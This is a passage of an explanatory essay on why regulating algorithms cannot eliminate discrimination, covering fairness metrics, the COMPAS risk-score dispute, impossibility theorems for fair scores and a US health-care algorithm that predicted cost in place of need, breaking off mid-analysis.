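# Why regulating algorithms cannot eliminate discrimination: residual error, conflicting standards of fairness and the limits of human oversight

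## What algorithm regulation asks for, and the terms needed to judge it

Algorithmic discrimination is worse treatment or worse outcomes for members of a protected group when an institution relies on software to score, rank or select people. A protected group is one that anti-discrimination law defines by a trait such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. The software usually contains a statistical model, which is a formula that a developer fits to records of past cases and then uses to estimate whether a new borrower will repay or a new defendant will be arrested again. Courts, employers, lenders, welfare offices, police forces and hospitals use such models, and legislators and agencies in the United States and Europe have written rules for them.

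The rules broadly require that software not discriminate, that someone test it for bias and that a person supervise it. Discrimination remains under such laws partly because of arithmetic, partly because of how people behave and partly because the rules, as worded, require less than a casual reader would suppose.

### Prejudice and discrimination

Prejudice is a hostile or favourable attitude towards a group. Lindemann (2026), in *The process of racial discrimination*, uses the psychologist Gordon Allport's classic definition of ethnic prejudice: "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization". Discrimination concerns what happens to people, whatever anyone felt, so either can occur without the other. A prejudiced landlord may treat all tenants alike for fear of the law, and in 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "unprejudiced discriminator", who goes along with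 an unfair norm. Policies can also discriminate without anyone being hostile. Lindemann gives the example of a firm that recruits through employee referrals and so tends to hire from the same networks, which disadvantages applicants with migration backgrounds.

Like the referral policy, a model has no attitudes, so it contains no prejudice to remove. Its developers' good intentions do not determine whether its results are discriminatory.

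Philosophers disagree about what counts as discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry starts from a generic definition, under which something is discriminatory if it disadvantages a victim because of some trait the victim has. It then considers an employer who never thinks about applicants' race but hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black than white people have one. The diploma rule can meet the definition if "because of" refers to causes, but not if it refers to the employer's motives. Most complaints about algorithms concern cases like this, so here "discrimination" covers worse outcomes whether or not prejudice is behind them.

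Eliminating discrimination is also a different aim from reducing it. *Systemic racism*, a review of research on US segregation, concludes that overt discrimination in housing and lending clearly declined in response to legislation, but that rental and sales agents still answer fewer emails from people with stereotypically Black names. A law can therefore work and be worth having even if much discrimination remains.

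### Four demands

Anti-discrimination law in the United States bans both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. EU law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. The EEOC's *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the US agency for job discrimination, explained that the law generally forbids a neutral hiring test that disproportionately excludes a group unless the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even then, the employer can lose if there was a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another test that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. If the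 test is justified and no such alternative exists, an employer can fully comply with the law and still reject one group more often than another.

The reach of disparate impact is now in dispute. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer credit, dropped it from enforcement of the main US law against discrimination in lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The agency conceded that the Supreme Court recognises such claims in employment and housing, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Two community organisations sued in October to undo the change, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. New Jersey, by contrast, adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the mortgage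 industry sued to block it. The industry argues that the rule forces lenders toward race-conscious choices, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. Whatever the courts decide, a lender who wants to close a gap between groups may have to take group membership into account, and the ban on disparate treatment limits how far the lender can go.

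In bias testing, a tester sorts a system's results for many people by group and compares how often the system selects members of each group or makes errors about them. Rules that require such testing often do not specify which of these figures should match, or how closely. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found no specific fairness metric in the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

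Disclosure rules require institutions to tell people when software was used to help make a decision about them. For example, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies, starting in January 2027, to give notice when software materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, homes or medical care. If the decision goes against the person, the company must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days.

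Human oversight is a person's duty and power to review, override or stop an algorithm's output. The Colorado statute gives people a right to "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision, though only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, and must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training for the task,
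- not default to the system's output,
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, what its limits are and which main factors produced it.

The third item is odd in a definition because it describes how a good reviewer behaves, and a legislature can't make reviewers behave that way just by writing it into law.

Colorado's law also shows that a legislature can adopt some of the four demands without the others. The state's 2024 act imposed a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The 2026 act removed that duty along with several testing requirements, as the privacy group EPIC complained in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Older civil rights law still applies, but the new act mainly provides for notice, correction of wrong data and review.

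### Counting errors

Testing a system for bias means counting its mistakes, usually with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the system's predictions with the actual outcomes. In an invented example, a tax office uses a model to pick returns for audit. The model flags some of the 1,000 returns filed, but auditors then check every return, so the office learns the truth about all the filers.

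| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error in the return | 180 (true positives) | 120 (false negatives) | 300 |
| No serious error | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Five figures follow from it.

- The base rate, the share of people who truly have the property, is 300 out of 1,000, or 30 per cent.
- The selection rate, the share the system flags, is 250 out of 1,000, or 25 per cent.
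- The false positive rate is 70 out of 700, or 10 per cent: among people with no serious error, the share the system wrongly flags.
- The false negative rate is 120 out of 300, or 40 per cent: among people with a serious error, the share the system misses.
- The positive predictive value is 180 out of 250, or 72 per cent: among flagged people, the share the system flags correctly.

The false discovery rate, here 28 per cent, is one minus the positive predictive value. It counts the same 70 people as the false positive rate but divides them by a different total. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) defines false positive and false negative rates as fractions of the people with a given true outcome, and the false discovery rate as a fraction of the people with a given prediction. In many public disputes about algorithms, the two sides cite different rates that are both accurate.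 Here, the tax office could say that it flags only 10 per cent of correct filers, and a newspaper could say that 28 per cent of the people it flags had filed correctly.

These figures combine all filers, so they cannot show whether there is discrimination. Suppose that half the filers are women and half are men, and that 100 of the women and 200 of the men made serious errors. That leaves 400 women and 300 men who filed correctly. If 20 of those women and 50 of those men are among the 70 false positives, the overall false positive rate is still 10 per cent, but the rate is 5 per cent for women and about 17 per cent for men.

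Fair treatment of the two groups can be defined in several ways. Demographic parity requires the office to flag women and men at the same rate. Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same for both. Calibration within groups applies to models that give each person a score. Among people given a score of 70 per cent, for example, the predicted outcome should occur for 70 per cent of the women and 70 per cent of the men. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) proved that when base rates differ between groups, as they do here, a score whose flags are equally but imperfectly reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

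Most systems produce a score first and a decision second. Somebody has to choose the threshold, which is the score above which the office flags a return. Suppose the office lowers it and now flags 400 people, 240 with serious errors and 160 without. The false negative rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent and the false positive rate rises from 10 to about 23 per cent, although the model has not changed. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) calls the ratio of false negatives to false positives the cost ratio. In the example it was 120 to 70 and is now 60 to 160. Testing the software cannot determine whether a missed error is worse than a needless audit, or by how much, because that is a value judgement.

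A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait. Deleting the race column from a dataset is the easiest safeguard to check, but it is weak. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of Stanford course notes, gives the example of a postal code that correlates with both race and the outcome. A model without race as an input can still produce different predictions for different racial groups because the postal code acts as a proxy.

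### Where error enters

Mistakes get into a system at several points, and a remedy at one point often does nothing at another. Many start with the choice of target. The tax office wants to predict errors in returns, but its files record only the errors that past auditors found. If those auditors looked hardest at small shopkeepers, the files overstate the shopkeepers' share of all errors. This is label bias, a systematic gap between the outcome a system learns to predict (the proxy) and the outcome that matters. Ordinary testing misses it because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes, standard validation checks whether the model predicts the proxy well, not whether the proxy measures the right thing.

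Data can mislead a model even when every label is correct. A dataset may contain too few members of some group for a model to learn much about them. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, adds that even flawless sampling does not remove historical bias, because an accurate record of an unequal society still contains the inequality. Developers also sometimes fit one model to populations that need separate ones. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives an example from medicine, where similar underlying conditions produce different symptoms and progress differently in men and women.

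Even if all of that is in order, the inputs limit what the model can predict. Take 100 filers whose returns look identical in every respect the model can use, 70 of whom made a serious error. The right score for each of them is 70 per cent. If the office flags them all, it wrongly flags 30 people, and if it flags none, it misses 70 serious errors. A better model would not help, because nothing in the inputs separates the 70 from the 30. More informative inputs might, but collecting them costs money and often reduces privacy, and they may exist for some groups and not for others. The choice of threshold then determines which kind of mistake the office makes and who bears it.

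After deployment, a system may be used on people unlike those its developers had in mind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites fingerprint authentication in India, which engineers designed in controlled conditions and officials then used at ration shops on labourers with worn fingerprints. The system's decisions can also distort later data. If auditors visit only the people the model flags, they find errors only among those people, and the next model is trained on those findings.

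The last terms describe the person who acts on the output. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* points out that developers typically leave this person out of their model of the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, as when a shop operator treats a rejected fingerprint as final. Selective adherence means following the advice when it agrees with one's own leanings and overriding it when it does not. A reviewer who does this can make a fairly even-handed system less even-handed.

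A system's residual error consists of the mistakes that remain after testing, correction and approval. How much comes from each source varies from case to case, and so does how the law treats it. In an abstract that appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois matches a discriminatory rule written into the code with disparate treatment, and a pattern a model learned from skewed data with disparate impact. For an untested design choice, he finds only a duty to investigate, which the law has barely developed.

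### Compared with what?

People who decide without software also make mistakes, and sometimes they discriminate. Lindemann cites reviews that find racial disparities attributable to discrimination in employment, education, housing, credit, consumer markets and health, with no sign of decline. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Systemic racism* that overt discrimination in housing and lending has fallen, but the two findings may measure different things, since discrimination can become less overt without becoming rarer.

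A fair assessment therefore compares an algorithm's error rates for each group with those of the process it replaced. An algorithm with a higher false positive rate for one group than another may still be an improvement on the caseworkers who made the decisions before. It may also be worse, and often nobody can tell, because the old process left no scores to audit. This weakens the case for banning every imperfect system, and equally the assumption that human involvement makes a system fair.

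Three claims need testing against systems that institutions have used or tried out. The first is that standards of fairness conflict, so that meeting one can mean failing another. The second is that errors remain after testing and affect some groups more than others. The third is that human overseers correct only some of those errors. The conflict between standards can be proved mathematically when groups have different base rates and prediction is imperfect. The size of the remaining errors and the share that overseers catch depend on the system and the people around it. Better data, design or training may reduce the errors and increase the share caught.

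## COMPAS: why a risk score cannot meet every standard of fairness at once

The conflict between standards of fairness became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most people who arrived at the jail answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe called scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

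In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the software was wrong about Black and white defendants roughly equally often, but in very different ways. ProPublica called this bias, and Northpointe denied it. Both sides had accurate figures from the same records.

### The same records, two conclusions

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. They treated a medium or high score as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants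 whom they could follow for two years, the counts were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

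ProPublica relied on the two error rates, both of which put Black defendants at a disadvantage. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed 28 per cent of the Black defendants and 48 per cent of the white ones.

Northpointe relied on the positive predictive value, the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. This was about 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones, which the company considered equal. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova confirmed this and found that the scores were also roughly calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

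ProPublica replied that Northpointe was looking at the score from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges, and that it looks different to defendants. A judge with a flagged person in front of her wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, which the predictive value measures. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to flag him anyway, which is the false positive rate.

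The gap in false flags persists with a higher bar than a medium score, which some critics thought was too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false flag. Criminal records do not fully explain the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

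The base rates are less trustworthy. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing mistake that had left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. The base rates also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the latest federal statistics she had. If they catch Black offenders more often than white ones, some of the 12-point gap in base rates comes from policing, and some of the white defendants recorded as not reoffending did reoffend but were not caught.

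### Why equally reliable flags bring unequal errors

Even with perfect records, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have been right, because a single equation connects the figures they cited. Take a group with base rate p. A share p of its members reoffend, and the score flags all of them except the false negatives, so the correct flags amount to p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If 60 per cent of flags are correct, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, and multiplying by this gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. The false positive rate compares them only with the people who do not reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group. Dividing by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

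FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups, and that the base rate is 50 per cent in one and 30 per cent in the other. For the first group the identity gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. For the second it gives 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 17 per cent. The same result in people:

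| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffend, missed | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct. The group with the higher base rate has more reoffenders to flag, so it also gets more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer non-reoffenders. A larger share of its non-reoffenders is therefore wrongly flagged. Race is not used in this calculation, so removing it from the inputs would not help. While the base rates differ, all three figures can match only if the score produces no wrong flags or no correct ones.

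A more accurate score would narrow the gap. With a predictive value of 0.9 and a false negative rate of 0.1, the false positive rates fall to 10 and 4 per cent. But a person in the first group who does not reoffend is still more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, because the ratio of the two rates depends only on the base rates.

The identity does not account for the whole gap between COMPAS's false positive rates for Black and white defendants. If the score had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for both races, at the levels ProPublica found for all defendants together (61 and 37 per cent), the recorded base rates would imply false positive rates of about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent. Base rates therefore explain a gap of about 16 points at that level of accuracy, and the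 other five or so are associated with COMPAS missing a far larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones.

A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept its predictive value equal across races and brought the Black false positive rate down to the white one, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise from 28 to about 70 per cent. The score would then miss most of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each race. In the United States, separate thresholds conflict with the ban on disparate treatment.

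### A proof for every kind of score

The identity is about yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, at every score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
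- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The proof is short. Calibration means that 100 people with a score of 0.7 include 70 reoffenders, so their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. This is true at every score, so it is true of the whole group, and the group's average score must equal its base rate p. Write y for the average score of those who reoffend and x for the average score of those who do not. Then

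p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and x would have to equal two different multiples of 1 − y. That is possible only if 1 − y is zero. So y is 1 and x is 0, which means that every reoffender has a score of 1 and everybody else a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and there is no conflict.

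If the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent, and reoffenders in both groups have an average score of 0.6, the equation gives people who do not reoffend an average score of 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second.

When base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet the three conditions is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but a judge cannot use that score to tell defendants apart. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that whether a more informative score can also meet all three depends on the data.

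The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the result also holds for human decision-makers, and they illustrate it with a medical test for a disease that more women than men carry. If base rates differ, a judge who decides whom to detain by reading the file, without software, and sometimes detains people who would not have reoffended cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups, however fair-minded she is. Courts that stopped using COMPAS would still face this conflict, but they would lose much of the evidence of it, because judges do not usually record a probability for each defendant that could be audited.

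### How close is close enough?

Both results concern exact equality, but few people who worry about discrimination would object to a gap of one percentage point. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Possibility of Fairness* what becomes possible if predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates need only be close between groups. They suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points might be acceptable, depending on the use.

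If both groups have the same predictive value of 0.6 and false negative rate of 0.4 as before, similar base rates produce similar false positive rates. Base rates of 35 and 30 per cent give false positive rates of 21.5 and 17.1 per cent, a gap of about 4 points, compared with 23 points when the base rates were 50 and 30 per cent.

Allowing small differences between groups on several measures at once can also shrink a large gap on another. Suppose the base rates are 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward County. If the predictive value is 60 per cent and the false negative rate 40 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates are 42 and 26 per cent. If the predictive value and the false negative rate are each five points higher in the first group, its false positive rate falls to 31 per cent, and the gap narrows from 16 points to 5. This is a good reason not to treat the impossibility results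 as a general excuse for large gaps.

Its drawback is that the people the score does not flag reoffend at different rates in the two groups, which in this example are 40 per cent in the first and 26 per cent in the second. A "low risk" label would therefore mean different things for the two groups, and a judge who noticed would have a reason to trust it less for the first. None of the three standards that Bell and colleagues combine covers the reliability of that label, but calibration does, because it applies to low scores as well as high ones.

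Bell and colleagues also tested their idea on real data, including data about exams, loans, diabetes and employment. They paired prediction tasks with traits such as sex or race, and in 29 of 32 pairs they found at least one selection of people that met all three standards within their tolerance. One of the three exceptions was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones.

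These selections came from an optimisation program that was given everyone's outcome and could therefore include whichever mistakes made the rates even. A court has only a questionnaire and a criminal record, which may not be enough to identify the same people. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that how to find such a model is still an open question. Some of the successes also involve selecting very few people. If a system selects 5 per cent of people and 30 per cent of its selections are wrong, it wrongly selects only 1.5 per cent of everyone. Both groups' false positive rates are then so low that they will usually fall within a few points of each other, even if one is three times the other. When people are divided more finely, say by race and sex together, the base rates tend to be further apart and fewer solutions remain.

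Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets their three conditions to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other or the score is within f(ε) of perfect prediction, where f(ε) is √ε multiplied by 1 or by 3√ε + 3/4, whichever is larger. For an error of 1 per cent, f is about 0.105. The recorded base rates in Broward County are 12 points apart, so a score this close to meeting all three conditions would have to give reoffenders an average of almost 0.9, far beyond what COMPAS can do. For an error of 5 per cent, f is about 0.32, and the theorem does not exclude even base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. The true limit may be stricter than this formula, but as proved, the theorem rules out near-exact fairness and leaves largely open whether a score could meet all three conditions within the tolerances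 that Bell and colleagues have in mind.

### Separating the score from the decision

Another way around the conflict is to apply different standards to different outputs. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the score to be calibrated and the final yes-or-no classification to have equal error rates across groups, with one threshold for everybody.

An invented case shows how this can work. Suppose that better data allow a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in both groups, with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent again. Among 1,000 people in the first group, the system flags 300 reoffenders and 100 others, so each flagged person receives a score of 0.75. Among 1,000 in the second, it flags 180 reoffenders and 140 others, so each receives 0.56. Unflagged people receive 0.33 in the first group and 0.18 in the second.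 Every score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 works for both groups, and the error rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem still holds, because people who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.42 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

Reich and Vijaykumar tried their method on the Broward County scores and removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The method works only if the inputs predict reoffending well enough. With weak data, flagged people in the group with the lower base rate would not reoffend often enough for a calibrated score to put them above the threshold. The method also leaves the predictive values unequal (75 and 56 per cent in the example), and this was the measure Northpointe had used to defend COMPAS. It also changes some scores at random, so two defendants with identical answers can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

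In Reich and Vijaykumar's lending example, a lender using the most accurate score approved 80 per cent of the more educated applicants who would have paid their bills, and 66 per cent of the less educated ones. Their method, here set to equalise only these approval rates, brought both to 73 per cent and raised the lender's losses by about 3 per cent. Leaving sensitive information out of the data, as many lenders do in the name of fairness, led to lower approval rates, of 60 and 52 per cent, and larger losses for the lender.

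A court might instead settle for calibrated scores and one kind of balance, such as the same average score in each group for people who do not reoffend. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show that if the developer cannot improve the score for the group it serves worse, the only option is to make it less accurate for the other group. Their method replaces the individual scores of some randomly chosen people in that other group with the group's base rate. They prove that no other method can satisfy both demands with fewer errors.

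If two groups have base rates of 35 and 30 per cent, and reoffenders have an average score of 0.6 in both, people who do not reoffend average 0.215 in the first group and 0.171 in the second. To raise the second figure to 0.215, the developer has to replace the individual scores of 34 per cent of the second group with that group's base rate. Reoffenders in that group then average only 0.50, so equalising one kind of error creates a gap in the other. With base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, the developer cannot equalise the averages for people who do not reoffend. Their average is 0.40 in the first group, and would be only 0.30 in the second even if everybody there received the base rate. Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle when they tried to equalise false positives on the COMPAS data. On heart disease data, where they equalised a weighted sum of both kinds of error for middle-aged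 and older adults, the method made predictions only slightly worse.

A third possibility is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates in non-trivial cases. A judge who uses such a score can be less sure that a 7 means the same thing for every defendant.

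### Do all the standards matter?

The conflict is less troubling if some of the standards are not requirements of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that calling the conflict a trade-off assumes both standards capture something important, and he argues that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin with a known bias and stand in one of two rooms. A predictor uses each coin's bias as the predicted chance of heads. It ignores which room each person is in, and no predictor could do better, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in either room.

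Yet the predictor's error rates can differ widely between the rooms. Suppose the first room has 80 coins that land heads 70 per cent of the time and 20 that land heads 20 per cent of the time, while the second has 20 of the former and 80 of the latter. The predictor flags every 70 per cent coin. On average, 40 coins in the first room land tails, 24 of them flagged, for a false positive rate of 60 per cent. In the second room, 70 land tails, 6 of them flagged, for a rate of about 9 per cent. Calibration holds in both rooms, and it is the only common standard that Hedden's argument does not reject.

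*People are not coins* (Hertweck et al., 2023) replies that a coin's bias is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score comes from the records of other people who gave similar answers. Nobody knows whether he resembles them in the ways that matter. If the records describe one group less well, its members bear more of the resulting mistakes. The coin example leaves out this problem, so it shows only that unequal error rates are compatible with fairness when the predictor already knows each individual's true chance.

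Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use statistics to reach a view similar to Hedden's. They argue that an institution should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then apply the same threshold to everyone. If risk is distributed differently in two groups, the error rates will differ, as in the two rooms. To equalise them, the institution would have to treat some low-risk people as high-risk or some high-risk people as low-risk, which can hurt members of both groups.

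Accurate estimates may require using a protected trait. Women reoffend less than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 47.5 per cent of the women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

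Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration is enough either. A bank that wants to turn away minority applicants can base its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If applicants of different races in the same neighbourhood default at about the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can still refuse creditworthy people because of where they live. A developer could produce the same result by accident, by leaving out useful information. Northpointe's demonstration that COMPAS was calibrated was therefore weak evidence that it was fair.

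Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the single threshold treats similarly risky people alike only if the score measures the right risk. When police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence, a model that predicts arrests overstates the risk that Black defendants pose. A common remedy is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted by unequal policing. But ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

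False positive rates also matter because wrongly flagging defendants harms them. Chouldechova considered a simple rule under which flagged defendants receive a longer sentence. If that sentence is 12 months longer, the error rates in Broward County mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have, whether or not the score is calibrated.

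But the false positive rate is easy to manipulate. In the example with a base rate of 50 per cent, the score wrongly flagged 200 of 500 people. If police began arresting another 500 people from the same group who posed hardly any risk, and the score flagged none of them, the rate would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. The same 200 people would still be wrongly flagged, and 500 more would have an arrest record. Equal rates also would not satisfy everyone who is wrongly flagged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes comparative complaints, which are about how one group fares next to another, from non-comparative ones. A man who spends months in jail because of a mistaken score has a non-comparative complaint, even if the score makes the same mistake just as often about everybody else.

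On balance, these arguments refute the claim that a gap in error rates proves discrimination. The gap in COMPAS could still have been harmful, depending on whether arrests were a fair measure of crime and whether the questionnaire left out information that would have identified more Black defendants as low risk. An unequal false positive rate is a good reason to investigate both.

### What a law has to specify

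If a statute requires only that risk scores be fair, Northpointe and ProPublica can both cite it in support of their positions. The decision about which figures should match across groups then falls by default to the developer, who chooses which test to publish, or to an auditor or the official who sets the threshold. None of them has to tell the public that there was a choice. The EU's AI Act leaves this decision open because it names no fairness metric. A public body can make the decision itself, as Amsterdam did when it chose a standard for its welfare check.

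A legislature that wants to decide for itself has to say which rates must be equal and how large a gap it will accept. With a tolerance of five points, COMPAS would have been legal in 2016 under a rule requiring equal predictive values but banned under one requiring equal false positive rates. The legislature also has to say which outcome predictions are checked against, because rates based on arrests inherit any bias in arrests. If it demands equal error rates, it should say whether institutions may use protected traits to achieve them.

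## A US health-care algorithm: predicting cost in place of need

A system can comply with a law that specifies which error rates must match and still be unfair if auditors calculate those rates against the wrong outcome. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and its users treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. This is a case of label bias, because cost was a less accurate measure of need for Black patients than for white patients.

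The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, such algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

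### Sicker at the same score

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this one's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict and the patients' later health records. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

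At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The researchers then simulated enrolment without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real algorithm would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation used patients' actual later conditions, which would not be available in advance. It also replaced only white patients with Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold were presumably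 also sicker than some patients above it.

### Why the score was accurate and still unfair

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race.

The algorithm's score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar average costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

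But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Take a Black patient and a white patient with the same illnesses. The Black patient has typically had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, so last year's claims are lower, and next year's probably will be too. An accurate forecast of cost therefore gives the Black patient a lower score. To get the same score as the white patient, the Black patient has to be sicker. Write R for the score, C for the following year's cost and H for the number of chronic conditions. Then, approximately,

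average C given R is the same for both groups, but average H given R is higher for Black patients.

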